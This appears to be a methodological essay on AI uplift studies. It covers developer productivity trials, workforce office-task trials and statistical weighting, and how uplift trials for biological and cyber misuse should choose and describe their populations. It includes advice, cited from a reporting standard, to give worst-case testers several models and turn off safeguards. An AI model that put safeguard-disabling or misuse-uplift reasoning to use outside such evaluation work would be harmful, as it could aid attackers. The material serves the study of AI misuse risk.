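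AI slowed the 44% of METR's participants who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the others. The one developer then known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having made a mistake on the survey and actually having over 100 hours of experience. Including this person's tasks reduced the speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours to about zero.

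The disagreement may come from how people used the AI. A developer can easily ignore a suggested line of code, but an assistant that edits several files produces changes that need checking. METR's developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and in the recordings METR analysed, they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. Better models cannot easily explain the disagreement, since the more favourable result came from the weaker AI of 2022 and 2023.

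The studies also measured different things. METR fixed the tasks before deciding who could use AI, while a count of pull requests can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces or take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In later work, METR distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the change in the value of their work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in the software they released.

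Even similar trials would normally disagree somewhat. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first METR trial, assumes that AI's effect varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase. The range is so wide because the assumed variation comes from other fields, but a single trial of 16 developers cannot show how much narrower it should be.

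## Office tasks and the national workforce

A national workforce is one of the easiest target populations to define. Its members can take part in trials, and official statistics give their numbers by age, education and occupation. Researchers studying office work can therefore look up some of the weights that nobody has for novices in biology or hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute's pilot, described in *AI and the future of work* (February 2026), aimed to measure an average of this kind. Its tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of occupations, which divides the general activities that jobs share into four categories. From each category, the researchers took the activity found in the most occupations and wrote an exercise that needed no specialist knowledge. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take part in studies,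 and gave a random subset access to a leading language model from early 2025.

| Task | Score with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% higher | Not significant | Not significant |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | 23% higher | Not significant | Not significant |
| Organising and planning work | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
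| Interpreting information for others | Not significant | 42% less | 102% more |
| Average of the four | 25% higher | Not significant | 61% more |

If the four tasks counted equally, an average gain of 25% requires scores on the two tasks without a significant change to have risen by about 28% on average, so "not significant" does not mean zero here. The institute attributes the planning result to AI's weakness at open-ended work, but the estimate may have been noisy. The AI graders agreed least with human graders on planning (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the other tasks), and inconsistent grades make a real effect harder to detect. The institute calls the results preliminary.

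The percentages come from analysing the logarithms of scores, which gives more weight to gains by people with low scores. Suppose AI raises one person's score from 20 to 30 and another's from 80 to 84. The average increase on the log scale is about 25%, but their combined score rises by only 14%. Even if AI added the same number of points to everyone's score, the percentage would depend on the group's mix of skill. A ministry interested in total output would do better to standardise the scores rather than their logarithms.

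### Weighting by official counts

To turn such a trial into a workforce average, researchers would divide the workforce into cells by age, education, occupation and skill, estimate the uplift in each cell, and weight each estimate by the official count of workers in that cell. But there are too many cells. Four age bands, three levels of education, the nine major groups in Britain's occupational classification and three levels of skill make 324 cells. A trial of 500 people would average about one and a half participants per cell, and most cells would have nobody in at least one arm.

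Partial pooling makes the problem manageable. Instead of a separate estimate for every cell, the regression has an overall uplift and an adjustment for each characteristic:

$$\tau_c=\tau+a_{\text{age}}+e_{\text{education}}+o_{\text{occupation}}+s_{\text{skill}}.$$

The model assumes that the adjustments for each characteristic follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's spread from the data. This pulls groups with few participants towards the overall average. For a single group with a raw estimate $d$ and a standard error $v$, the pooled estimate is roughly

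$$w\,d+(1-w)\,\hat\tau,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+v^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true uplift between groups. Survey researchers call the whole procedure multilevel regression and poststratification.

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points within each arm, that AI adds 10 points on average, and that $\sigma$ is 3 points between the nine occupational groups. One group has 55 of the 500 participants and a raw uplift of 20 points, with a standard error of 5.4 points. Its $w$ is therefore 0.24, and its pooled estimate is 12.4 points. With ten times as many participants in the trial, the pooled estimate would be 17.6 points.

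Suppose this group is a ninth of the sample but 30% of the workforce. Weighting the raw estimates by workforce shares raises the overall average from 10 to 12.1 points, while weighting the pooled estimates raises it only to 10.5. If $\sigma$ is right, 10.5 is the better guess, because a raw estimate so far from the average is probably partly luck. But such a small change may mean that the trial was too small to tell the groups apart, rather than that the panel resembled the workforce.

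Several of the inputs for Britain are missing or only partly suitable:

| Input | What exists |
|---|---|
| Workers by age, education and occupation | Counts from the census and the Labour Force Survey |
| General skills | Literacy and numeracy scores for a sample of adults in England, from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills |
| Skill at the trial's tasks without AI | No national figures |
| Use of AI | Surveys, which go out of date quickly |
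| Hours spent on each activity | Mainly ratings of how important an activity is to an occupation |

The gap in the third row is the most serious. Researchers could fill it by giving a short version of the trial's own skill test to a random sample of workers. They could instead give trial participants a literacy or numeracy test that already has national results, but that helps only if scores on the test predict who gains from AI.

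The institute describes the pilot as "targeted at a representative sample", but the published results include no baseline skill test, no weights and no breakdown of participants by age, education or occupation. The 25% is therefore an average over 500 panel members. It may be close to the figure for the workforce, but readers cannot check this from what has been published.

### What a matched panel leaves unmatched

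A panel company can fill quotas for age, sex and region and still recruit people who differ from the workforce in how much they gain from AI. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023), for example, reports an early British trial of ChatGPT, run in July 2023 on 1,041 people recruited by the polling company YouGov. It describes the sample as largely representative of working-age people in Britain. YouGov had first asked 34,211 people whether they had a ChatGPT account, and it recruited only from the 5,350 (16%) who did. The sample was two-thirds male, and 79% had a degree.

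The researchers also ran their main analysis with weights. The gains below are in points on a five-point scale.

| Task | Gain without weights | Gain with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an email | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Assessing two arguments | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Understanding a complex text | 1.35 | 1.42 |

Weighting barely changed the results, but no set of weights can represent people without an account, because none of them took part. If they would have gained half as much as participants did on the comprehension task, the average over everyone YouGov asked would be 0.78 points instead of 1.35. That difference is several times larger than any change from weighting in the table.

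Differences in gains between demographic groups can also reflect differences in how many people used the tool. On the comprehension task, people aged 35 or under gained 1.47 points and people over 50 gained 0.97. However, 81% of the younger group said they used ChatGPT when encouraged to, compared with 50% of the older group. Dividing each group's gain by the difference in use between the arms, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, gives about 2 points for both groups. The younger group may therefore have gained more on this task mostly because more of them were willing to use ChatGPT. If older workers have since become more willing, weighting the 2023 results by age would introduce an error.

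Matching on occupation does not solve this either. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample of US workers and found that generative AI had spread to many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used it. Two accountants of the same age with the same degree may therefore differ greatly in their experience with AI. An online panel probably over-represents experienced AI users, since its members already choose to do paid work on a screen.

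Education is a more promising characteristic to weight by, because official statistics cover it well and it sometimes predicts uplift. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through three survey panels. Participants had to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people who had completed less than half of a degree or none of one, and by 0.83 among the rest. If a share $p$ of a population is in the first group, the average is

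$$0.83+0.41p.$$

This gives an average of about 1.01 for the sample, where $p$ is 44%, and 1.12 for a population where $p$ is 70%. A large change in the mix of education moves the average by only about a tenth.

Haslberger and colleagues found no clear difference in gains by education, but they studied different tasks, and people without a degree who already had a ChatGPT account in mid-2023 were probably unusual. The Argentine trial has a similar but milder selection problem. Participants needed a personal computer, which excluded slightly more people with less education, and 35% of those eligible did not finish. The two arms had similar completion rates, so the comparison between them is probably sound. But weighting by education still assumes that less educated people with a computer and the patience to finish gain as much as those who lacked either.

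Motivation is harder to match because no official survey measures it. The Argentine participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos for about 20 minutes' work, equivalent to more than 15 hours at the minimum wage. People working for a prize may check an AI's answer more carefully than they would in their ordinary work. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reports that experimental tasks are often more clearly specified than real work, and that fewer than a third of employees in firms adopting AI use it. An uplift measured when participants have AI open in front of them therefore does not predict what happens when an employer buys licences.

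### Averaging over tasks

The pilot's headline figures average over tasks as well as people. A workforce average needs both sets of weights. Let $q_g$ be the share of workers in group $g$, $h_{gk}$ the share of their working time that they spend on activity $k$, and $\tau_{gk}$ their uplift on that activity. Then

$$\tau=\sum_g q_g\sum_k h_{gk}\,\tau_{gk}.$$

Giving the four tasks equal weight amounts to assuming that everyone spends a quarter of their time on each. The 61% rise in points per minute shows how much this matters. Interpreting information had a rise of 102%, so the other three tasks must have averaged about 49% on the log scale. Keeping those three in equal proportion gives the following:

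| Share of work spent interpreting information | Average rise in points per minute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54% |
| 25% (the pilot's weights) | 61% |
| 70% | 84% |

Using scores instead of points per minute would change which jobs appear to benefit, because the clearest gains in score were in monitoring and drafting. Points per minute also treats a 10-point answer that took five minutes as equal to a 20-point answer that took ten. That may be reasonable for a draft that someone else will improve, but not for safety reports, because two poor ones are less useful than one good one.

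UK AISI notes that all four activities occur in all 412 of Britain's occupational groups. That makes them a sensible choice for a pilot, but an activity can occur in a job without taking up much of it. A nurse and a warehouse manager both monitor their surroundings, but neither does it mainly by answering questions on a screen. O*NET has 41 general activities, and the pilot provides no estimate for the other 37, though UK AISI plans to test more of them.

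The exercises required no specialist knowledge, so they also could not show whether specialists gain more or less in their own field. Lichtinger similarly objects in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments that give everyone the same tasks reveal little about inequality between workers in different occupations, whose tasks differ. If AI helps clerks catch up with lawyers at writing a memo, the average effect on clerks still depends on how many memos clerks write.

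The weights may also change once people have AI. Today's time shares give no weight to work that people cannot do, even if they could do it with AI.

### Apprentices and AI literacy

In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 German apprentices in the final year of two IT apprenticeships, at twelve vocational schools in six federal states. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned apprentices either a ChatGPT account or no internet access, the normal condition in their exams. Everyone then did three tasks for their occupation, one from the apprenticeship curriculum and two requiring skills expected of early-career software or network engineers.

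AI roughly doubled apprentices' performance. It raised the share of available points they earned by 44 percentage points on the task within their training and by 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond it. Part of the improvement came from apprentices attempting work they would otherwise have left blank. After each task, apprentices answered four comprehension questions without AI, and those who had used AI on the task did no worse than the others and sometimes did better.

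These gains are relative to working without any internet, so they are not comparable with uplift over a search engine. The participants were also close to qualifying in IT, so the trial does not show how much AI would help a baker with the same network task.

The design measured general skill well. According to Brosch and colleagues' registration of the trial, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), apprentices drew lots for their arm, and all completed a ten-minute baseline task before those in the AI arm learned that they would have ChatGPT. Access could not affect baseline scores unless apprentices guessed their arm from the room or computer they were given. The researchers planned to examine whether uplift varied with ability and education, and separately with AI literacy, meaning how well people understand and can use AI.

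Effects were generally larger among apprentices who rated their AI literacy above the median, but they did not vary systematically with earlier schooling. The literacy difference came mainly from questions about using AI effectively, not from questions about how it works. Everyone in the trial had nearly completed the same kind of training, so differences in education could explain less than they could among Argentine adults. Even so, the result suggests that general skill may not be enough to predict uplift. In the wet-laboratory trial, by contrast, the uncertain estimate pointed towards smaller gains for people with more language-model experience.

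Two modifiers can work in opposite directions. In the Argentine trial, people with more education gained less overall, but their chat logs showed somewhat more effective use of the assistant. Suppose that uplift depends on both general skill and AI literacy:

| General skill | Uplift, low AI literacy | Uplift, high AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 15 points | 35 points |
| Higher | 5 points | 25 points |

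In a trial where half of each skill group has high AI literacy, the average uplift is 25 points for lower-skilled people and 15 for higher-skilled people. Adjusting for skill alone would predict an average of 20 points in any workforce that is half lower-skilled. But if only 20% of the lower-skilled workers and 60% of the higher-skilled workers have high AI literacy, the group averages are 19 and 17 points. The overall average falls only slightly, to 18, but the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 2. If only 10% of each group had high AI literacy, the workforce average would be 12 points.

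To use these weights, researchers would need to know how common high AI literacy is in the workforce. A median split from the trial does not help, because half the apprentices are above their own median by definition, and that median score might be near the top of the whole workforce. Surveys of AI use are only a rough substitute. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Time at Work* that 45% of US workers used AI for work at least once a month, but people can use a chatbot every day and still use it badly. Researchers would need to ask trial participants and a national sample the same questions about using AI, preferably in the same year. A short practical test would be more reliable than self-ratings.

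## Whether to average when the population is would-be attackers

Nobody counts the people who would try to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, as official statistics count accountants, and researchers can't recruit them. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Participants who stand in for attackers in such studies may differ from attackers of the same skill in motives, incentives and constraints.

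A population average requires weights, and for attackers the weights would be guesses. Researchers can state their guesses, report no average, or study something other than a population. The choice depends on what the figure is for, and even a correct average is not enough to judge how much harm AI adds.

### Successes depend on attempts

Suppose that low-skill people make 1,000 attempts at some harmful task each year and high-skill people make 10. AI raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points for the low-skill group and by 5 percentage points for the high-skill group. If the number of attempts stays the same, AI adds 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 successes a year in the low-skill group and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in the high-skill group. The low-skill group accounts for four-fifths of the extra successes, even though its uplift per attempt is much smaller.

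AI may also change how many people try. A chatbot might convince someone that a plan is feasible, while refusals or fear of monitoring might put someone else off. Let $N_x$ be the number of attempts at skill level $x$ without AI and $N'_x$ the number with it, and let $p_x(0)$ and $p_x(1)$ be the success rates without and with AI. Then

$$\text{extra successes}=\sum_x N_x\{p_x(1)-p_x(0)\}+\sum_x (N'_x-N_x)\,p_x(1).$$

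The first sum is the uplift on attempts that would have happened anyway. The second sum covers new attempts, which contribute their full success rate, not just the uplift. In the table, AI is assumed to raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% for low-skill people and from 10% to 15% for high-skill people.

| Attempts with AI (low skill, high skill) | Extra low-skill successes | Extra high-skill successes | Total | Average uplift per attempt |
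|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10 (no change) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 points |
| 2,000 and 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.22 points |
| 1,000 and 30 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.34 points |
| 2,000 and 30 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 0.27 points |

When low-skill attempts double, the average uplift falls slightly but the number of extra successes more than doubles. AI could cause harm even with no uplift. If it left success rates unchanged but encouraged enough people to raise low-skill attempts from 1,000 to 4,000, there would be three more successes. AI could also deter attempts. If fear of being caught cut low-skill attempts from 1,000 to 300, that group would have 0.9 successes instead of 1, although AI helped everyone who still tried.

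An uplift trial can't measure any of this, because its participants attempt the task when the researchers ask them to. It may also miss the uplift that matters most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, a trial would need roughly 16,000 participants, compared with about 1,400 for a rise from 10% to 15%.

Successful attacks also differ in how much damage they do. If the number of attempts stays the same, the 0.5 extra high-skill successes add more harm than the 2 extra low-skill successes when each high-skill success does more than four times as much damage as a low-skill one. AI could also make an attack that would have succeeded anyway more damaging, which a pass-or-fail outcome would not record.

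### Declaring a population

A trial's average gives a weight to each skill level, even if researchers don't say which population it represents. A reader who applies that average to attackers assumes they have the same mix of skill as the people who answered the trial's advertisement. If researchers instead state a guess about the attackers' mix, such as 80% low skill, 15% middle and 5% high, others can dispute it and redo the calculation.

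With the invented trial's uplifts of 20, 15 and 5 points, that guess gives an average of 18.5 points. A guess of 40% low, 30% middle and 30% high skill gives 14. The two guesses are very different, but their averages differ by less than the trial's standard error of about 6 points. Estimates of the number of extra successes could differ much more, because they also depend on the number of attempts, and guesses about that could easily differ tenfold.

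A more serious objection is that weighting by skill cannot make participants behave like attackers. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at a single attempt from 1% to 1.5%. A participant who tries once gains half a percentage point. For an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 39.5% to 53%, a gain of 13.5 points.

Researchers can narrow this gap a little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally suggests paying participants an hourly rate suited to their skill, plus bonuses for reaching milestones, to approximate a determined attacker's motivation. It bases this advice on interviews with people who have run uplift studies. Paskov and colleagues note, however, that rewards also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI.

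A declared population is therefore most useful as one of several scenarios, each published with its weights. Paskov and colleagues similarly suggest combining uplift estimates with scenario analysis and forecasting when policymakers' questions change faster than a single study can answer them.

### Whether a sample has to be representative

Epidemiologists have long disagreed about whether researchers should aim for a representative sample. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that opinion polls and public-health applications may need representativeness, but say that it is "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". They note that immunologists do not look for a representative sample of hamsters. Their reply to comments on the paper, *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013), endorses another epidemiologist's criticism that the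 planners of a large US children's study had confused statistical inference, from a sample to the population it came from, with scientific inference, about how the world works.

Critics answered that results from volunteers can be misleading. In a large American cohort of volunteers, heavy drinkers had a lower risk of stroke, which is surprising because alcohol raises blood pressure. One explanation is that heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are unusually healthy in other ways. Random assignment protects an uplift trial from this error by spreading unusual volunteers across both arms, but the trial's result may still not apply to people who never volunteered.

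Nohr and Olsen (2013) point out that once researchers have identified a cause, they can say how important it is in a given population only if they know how common the other contributing causes are there, and that changes over time. Applying a trial's average uplift to would-be attackers requires the same knowledge about the attackers.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether AI can help a novice past a particular obstacle, which researchers can answer by studying a well-chosen group of volunteers because it concerns how something works. The other is how many more attacks AI will cause. That concerns one population at one time, so it is much closer to the public-health applications for which Rothman and colleagues make an exception.

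### A separate figure for each skill level

If the weights are unknown, researchers can publish the uplift at each skill level and let readers apply their own weights. Each figure then describes people the researchers observed. Separate figures can also reveal a group that AI harms, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns an average can hide.

A study with this aim should not recruit in proportion to the population. This is consistent with *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher, 2014). If 5% of a population is highly skilled, a representative sample of 200 includes about ten highly skilled people, or five in each arm. At the success rates in the invented trial, the standard error of their estimated uplift would be 31 percentage points. Recruiting equal numbers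 at each of the three skill levels would reduce it to 12.

*Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* describes a related benefit of using several unrepresentative samples, for instance from different age groups. They may show an effect that disappears when researchers pool everyone into one representative sample.

Yates and Cochran made a similar point about agricultural trials in 1938 (quoted in Senn, 2022). They accepted that researchers can rarely choose trial sites at random, and suggested deliberately including sites with extreme conditions. Non-random selection then does harm only if it leaves out some types of site and so narrows the range of conditions. By the same reasoning, an uplift study should include complete beginners and established experts, even if most available volunteers fall in between.

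The drawback is that separate figures leave the hardest step, choosing the weights, to the reader. An official who sees uplifts of 20, 15 and 5 points still has to decide whether a model is safe to release, and might look only at the largest figure or weight all three equally. The separate figures are also noisier than the overall average. With three levels, there is a 14% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level when AI has no effect on anyone. The guidelines therefore recommend naming the subgroups in advance and testing whether the effect differs between them, instead of running a separate test in each.

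Researchers can still publish averages for a few stated mixes of skill levels alongside the uplift at each level. They should not publish only the averages, because readers can't work out the uplift at each level from them.

### Studying mechanisms instead

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, think that recruiting a truly representative population for this kind of study is "probably impossible". They think studies should instead try to understand how uplift works, rather than find that it occurs in one population and not another. They also see little use for formal hypothesis tests, because participants vary so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation.

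They want a detailed record of what people do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, instead of a single success rate. Observers' notes would count as much as the numerical results. Researchers would divide the task into segments so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. They would welcome a varied group of participants and record each person's background as far as ethics rules allow.

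Knowing the points where AI helps or fails can be useful even when the population is unknown. A chatbot's wrong description of equipment may hold up novices anywhere, and a developer can see the error. Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose turning these points into automated tests that developers could run on every new model. The notebook checks in the reanalysis of the wet-laboratory trial's cloning task show how much such records can change how a result is interpreted.

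Identifying a mechanism without measuring its rate does not show how many successes AI adds. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and random assignment is designed to handle it. Romero-Severson and colleagues defend their approach partly by arguing that uplift studies do not currently feed into a single yes-or-no decision, but developers whose safety policies contain thresholds do have to make such decisions. Mechanisms may also vary between populations. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that younger people use AI in fundamentally different ways from older people.

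### Starting with experts

Both laboratory trials described earlier recruited novices. The main argument for studying experts instead is that a model might become useful to them well before it could guide a beginner through the whole task. People who know a field ask better questions, notice wrong answers and may need help with only one obstacle. Under a policy triggered by novice uplift, the warning would then come late.

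Two past cases give this view some support. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trials also provide a little evidence. In a 2024 OpenAI test of written biological plans, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among people with PhDs and by 0.25 among students. With 50 people in each group, neither increase was statistically significant.

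The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a mass killing given the means. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 such people. If 200,000 people there have a PhD in biology, the expected number of willing experts is 0.2. Even if AI took those experts from certain failure to certain success, it would add only 0.2 expected successes. Raising the success rate among the 300 by 0.07 percentage points would add about as many.

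This calculation assumes that experts are no more willing to attack than anyone else, that everyone acts alone, and that a success does the same damage whoever achieves it. All three assumptions are doubtful. The calculation also doesn't address the argument about timing, which depends on whether experts gain first. They may not, since novices had the larger estimated gain on the easiest of RAND's cyber exercises, and expertise adds little when an agent does the whole job. Researchers could find out which group gains first by giving novices and experts the same tasks and successive models, and reporting the two groups' results separately.

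### Estimating a worst case

Paskov and colleagues point out that decisions about misuse often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects. If one attacker in a thousand could do enormous damage, an average that mostly reflects the other 999 may seem irrelevant.

A worst-case study would give AI users every advantage. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought participants in tests of the most a model can do should have AI training or already be familiar with the tools. The advice also includes giving people several models, so that one can check another's work, and turning off safeguards.

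The best result in the AI arm depends heavily on the number of participants, which makes it an unreliable summary of such a study, even though it is the simplest. If everyone has a 1% chance of success, an arm of 30 people has a 26% chance of at least one success, and an arm of 150 has a 78% chance. A success with AI is also not evidence of uplift if the same person would have succeeded without it. In the penetration-testing trial, someone working without AI got the highest score.

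A sounder method is to recruit people who are likely to do well, equip them properly, randomise them and report the difference between the arms. The result is still an average over a declared population. It is not an upper limit on what an attacker could do, since attackers may have months to work on the problem and can choose another method. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule it out on others.

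### Users who improve

The interviewee who warned about other routes also said that people often confuse how well users can do a task with AI now with how well they would do if a company released a model and users became much better at working with AI over the next few years. Safety decisions often depend on the second, but a trial with ordinary participants measures only the first. Another interviewee said that even repeating the trial with the same people six months later could give a different result, because they would be more familiar with language models.

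The practitioners suggested dealing with differences in AI literacy by screening people for it, training everyone, stratifying the random assignment by previous experience, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Screening and training change the estimand because they make the people whose average the trial estimates more like skilled future users. Stratifying and adjusting make the arms comparable without changing the population.

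These views come from just 16 interviewees, out of 53 people Paskov and colleagues approached. Fourteen of the 16 worked at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the views do not reflect experience with 2026 models.

### What authors should state

Two sets of reporting advice cover how to describe a study's population. The 28 criteria in the first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* apply to benchmarks, so its advice on uplift studies is in an appendix. The 2026 trial guidelines cover randomised studies, but researchers have not yet tested whether following them improves study quality.

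| Subject | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Appendix to *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
|---|---|---|
| Intended population | Its expertise and AI literacy, and the reason for choosing it | The features the researchers were looking for, and what "novice" meant in practice |
| People who took part | How closely they match the intended population, overall and in each arm | How researchers recruited them, and their age, education and subject background |
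| Experience with AI | Previous use and AI literacy, measured before random assignment | Previous experience, and any training the study provided |
| Limits | When readers should not extrapolate the findings | How a convenience sample may have affected the results |

The appendix warns about organisations that recruit their own staff, or only people with security clearance, as participants. Employees of an AI company may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with clearance may know far more about the subject.

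Following this advice would show whom a result describes. It would not produce an estimate of expected harm, because the advice on population does not tell trial teams to ask how many people at each skill level might attempt the task. A team may know no more about this than anyone else, but it could at least state that it made no assumptions about attempts when calculating its figure.

### The actors in safety thresholds

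*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that a developer's report name the type of actor the developer is concerned about, such as novices, experts, individuals or small groups. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns novices with a basic relevant technical background, while the "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. An average over a mixture of novices and experts would not be the right evidence for either threshold.

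Even novices in a trial may not match the would-be attackers a policy describes. Amazon's study of biological planning excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree, but a biology graduate would fit the example of a "basic technical background" in the earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

An average over people who fit OpenAI's definition is relevant to the "High" threshold, but the threshold's wording doesn't specify how many novices must benefit. Suppose AI raises novices' average success rate from zero to 2%. It could have given every novice a 2% chance, or made two in every 100 certain to succeed without helping the rest. A trial can't distinguish these cases if each person attempts only one task, but it could if each person attempted several similar tasks, because in the second case the same few people would succeed each time.

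The threshold also compares AI with the tools available in 2021. Control participants who use today's internet with chatbots blocked may still find material written with AI's help and better tutorials than existed in 2021. If these help them, the uplift over 2021 tools is larger than the trial's estimate.

Both of OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model could enable someone to do, so they do not require an estimate of how skilled attackers are as a group. Even if someone could calculate an average over all would-be attackers, it would not show whether a model had crossed either threshold. The number of attempts matters more when deciding later how much to spend on safeguards, because their benefit depends on how many attacks they would prevent.
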